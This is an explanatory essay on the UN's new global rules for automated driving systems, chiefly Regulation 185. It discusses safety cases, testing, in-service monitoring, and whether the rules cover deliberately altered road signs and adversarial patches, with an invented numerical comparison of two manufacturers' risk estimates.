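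Regulation 185 can hardly take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still calls it a draft and the 1958 Agreement gives member countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating the global regulation into their own law or explain why they cannot.

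Both texts ask for the same main things:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs procedures for the whole life of the driving system, and auditors examine them.
- **Credible tests.** The manufacturer tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, and must show that each of these, including the simulation software, gives trustworthy results.
- **A safety case.** This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
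- **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer tracks how its cars perform and reports critical and significant occurrences. Each car carries a recorder for the relevant data.

In March 2026, a Japanese official who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The remark is in the session reports reprinted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

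The duty to prove that a simulation is credible is stricter than the speed assistance test, which allows an "equivalent" procedure without defining it. For simulated patches, the proof would have to cover each range of distance separately, given AdvScene's errors at 3 metres and beyond. Regulators may extend the idea to older rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop has discussed virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other regulations, based on a proposal by the United Kingdom and the European Commission that builds on Regulation 185.

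### Whether the new rules reach altered surroundings

Official descriptions of the rules do not mention a test with altered signs. NHTSA's outline of the draft has six headings, from the driving task to monitoring after deployment, and none concerns tampering with the car's surroundings. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation in similar terms.

The general duties may still cover such attacks. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rules, says that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and that the manufacturer must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. A driverless car that misses a stop sign because of a few stickers has driven worse than a competent human and broken a traffic rule, regardless of who put the stickers up. The comparison with a human driver limits what a speed assistance camera has to do, but here it would count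 against the manufacturer.

That argument is weaker for attacks that would also confuse a person, such as a well-made false sign. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes an intermediate case, in which a traffic sign is projected onto the wall of a building or shown on an electronic billboard. The camera image may be identical to that of a metal sign, so the car needs context to tell the two apart. A human driver usually has that context, and a manufacturer would have to show that its car does too.

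Monitoring will catch such attacks only if they have consequences. A car that runs a stop sign and hits someone will certainly produce a report, but one that crosses an empty junction may not. The rules on cyber incidents also fit these attacks poorly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a draft amendment to the guidance. The amendment would make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit and would drop a separate entry for manipulation of the system's control channel. A sticker doesn't threaten a control unit in the usual sense, so the manufacturer would more naturally treat a misread sign as an ordinary perception error, and the authority might never learn that someone had caused it.

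The texts are likely to change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for a mandate for a second phase with at least two rounds of amendments. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles has been collecting definitions and examples and plans to submit a reference document in June 2027. Canada's representative welcomed that group's work in January 2026 but urged experts not to treat regulation as mature enough yet, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. China is going beyond the common text with more detailed national rules.

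### Comparing two safety cases

The main attraction of a safety case is that it isn't limited to a fixed set of tests. Assessors can ask a manufacturer about projectors at dusk as easily as about stickers at noon, and the case can address a new attack without a change in the law. The case can also take account of the whole car, including safeguards such as the route check that blocked steering attacks in the simulator tests by Wong and colleagues.

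The price is that two safety cases are very hard to compare. Suppose that each manufacturer estimates the number of crashes that altered signs will cause:

H = λ · p · u · h

Here λ is the number of altered signs its cars will meet in a billion kilometres, p is the probability that the camera misreads one, u is the share of those misreadings the rest of the car fails to correct, and h is the share of uncorrected misreadings that end in a crash. The figures below are invented.

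| | λ | p | u | h | Crashes per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer A | 10 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.005 |
| Manufacturer B | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.05 |

B's camera is ten times harder to fool, but B's estimate of the danger is ten times higher because B expects to meet a hundred times as many altered signs. Nobody knows the true λ. It could rise suddenly if somebody published a pattern that worked, and an estimate based on last year's roads would then be useless.

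An attacker can also choose a sign at a junction where the map is out of date and the cross traffic is fast, so that p, u and h are all high at once. Multiplying their averages may then give a figure that is far too low for such signs. A careful safety case would account for this, but the authority has to notice when one does not.

Much therefore depends on who examines the safety case. A country that doubts another's approval of a reflector can buy a few samples and measure them, but anyone who doubts a safety case needs the manufacturer's evidence, much of it confidential, and the expertise to judge it. Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities in Regulation 185 would extend to countries that merely receive an approval, and the British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them. The other countries are relying on that authority's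 judgment of the safety case rather than on measurements, as they would be for a reflector.

Manufacturers also supply most of the evidence themselves, and the diesel case is reason enough not to accept it unchecked. A UN guidance document, listed for the forum's session in November 2026, is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules more consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It explains how to structure a safety case and what counts as evidence, but according to an earlier draft it adds no new obligations.

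By contrast, if A and B both had to take the illustrative road test as a fixed test with three patches, the difference between their cameras would be obvious and neither could dispute it. But the result would cover only those patches and would not show how often anyone puts up patches.

A safety case and a fixed test can be combined without much difficulty, because the safety case needs a value for p and the test can supply it. A regulator could require every manufacturer to measure p with the same test and report the result separately, before any allowance for maps or other sensors. It could also set a common λ and publish a minimum list of attacks that every safety case must address, much as Common Criteria evaluations of tachographs do not let a manufacturer delete a threat. Manufacturers would still have to argue everything else, but could choose how. The common test would need new patches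 regularly, and changing the law each time would be too slow. It would be more practical to put the patches in the guidance document, although as long as guidance cannot create obligations, the regulation itself would have to contain the duty to run the test.
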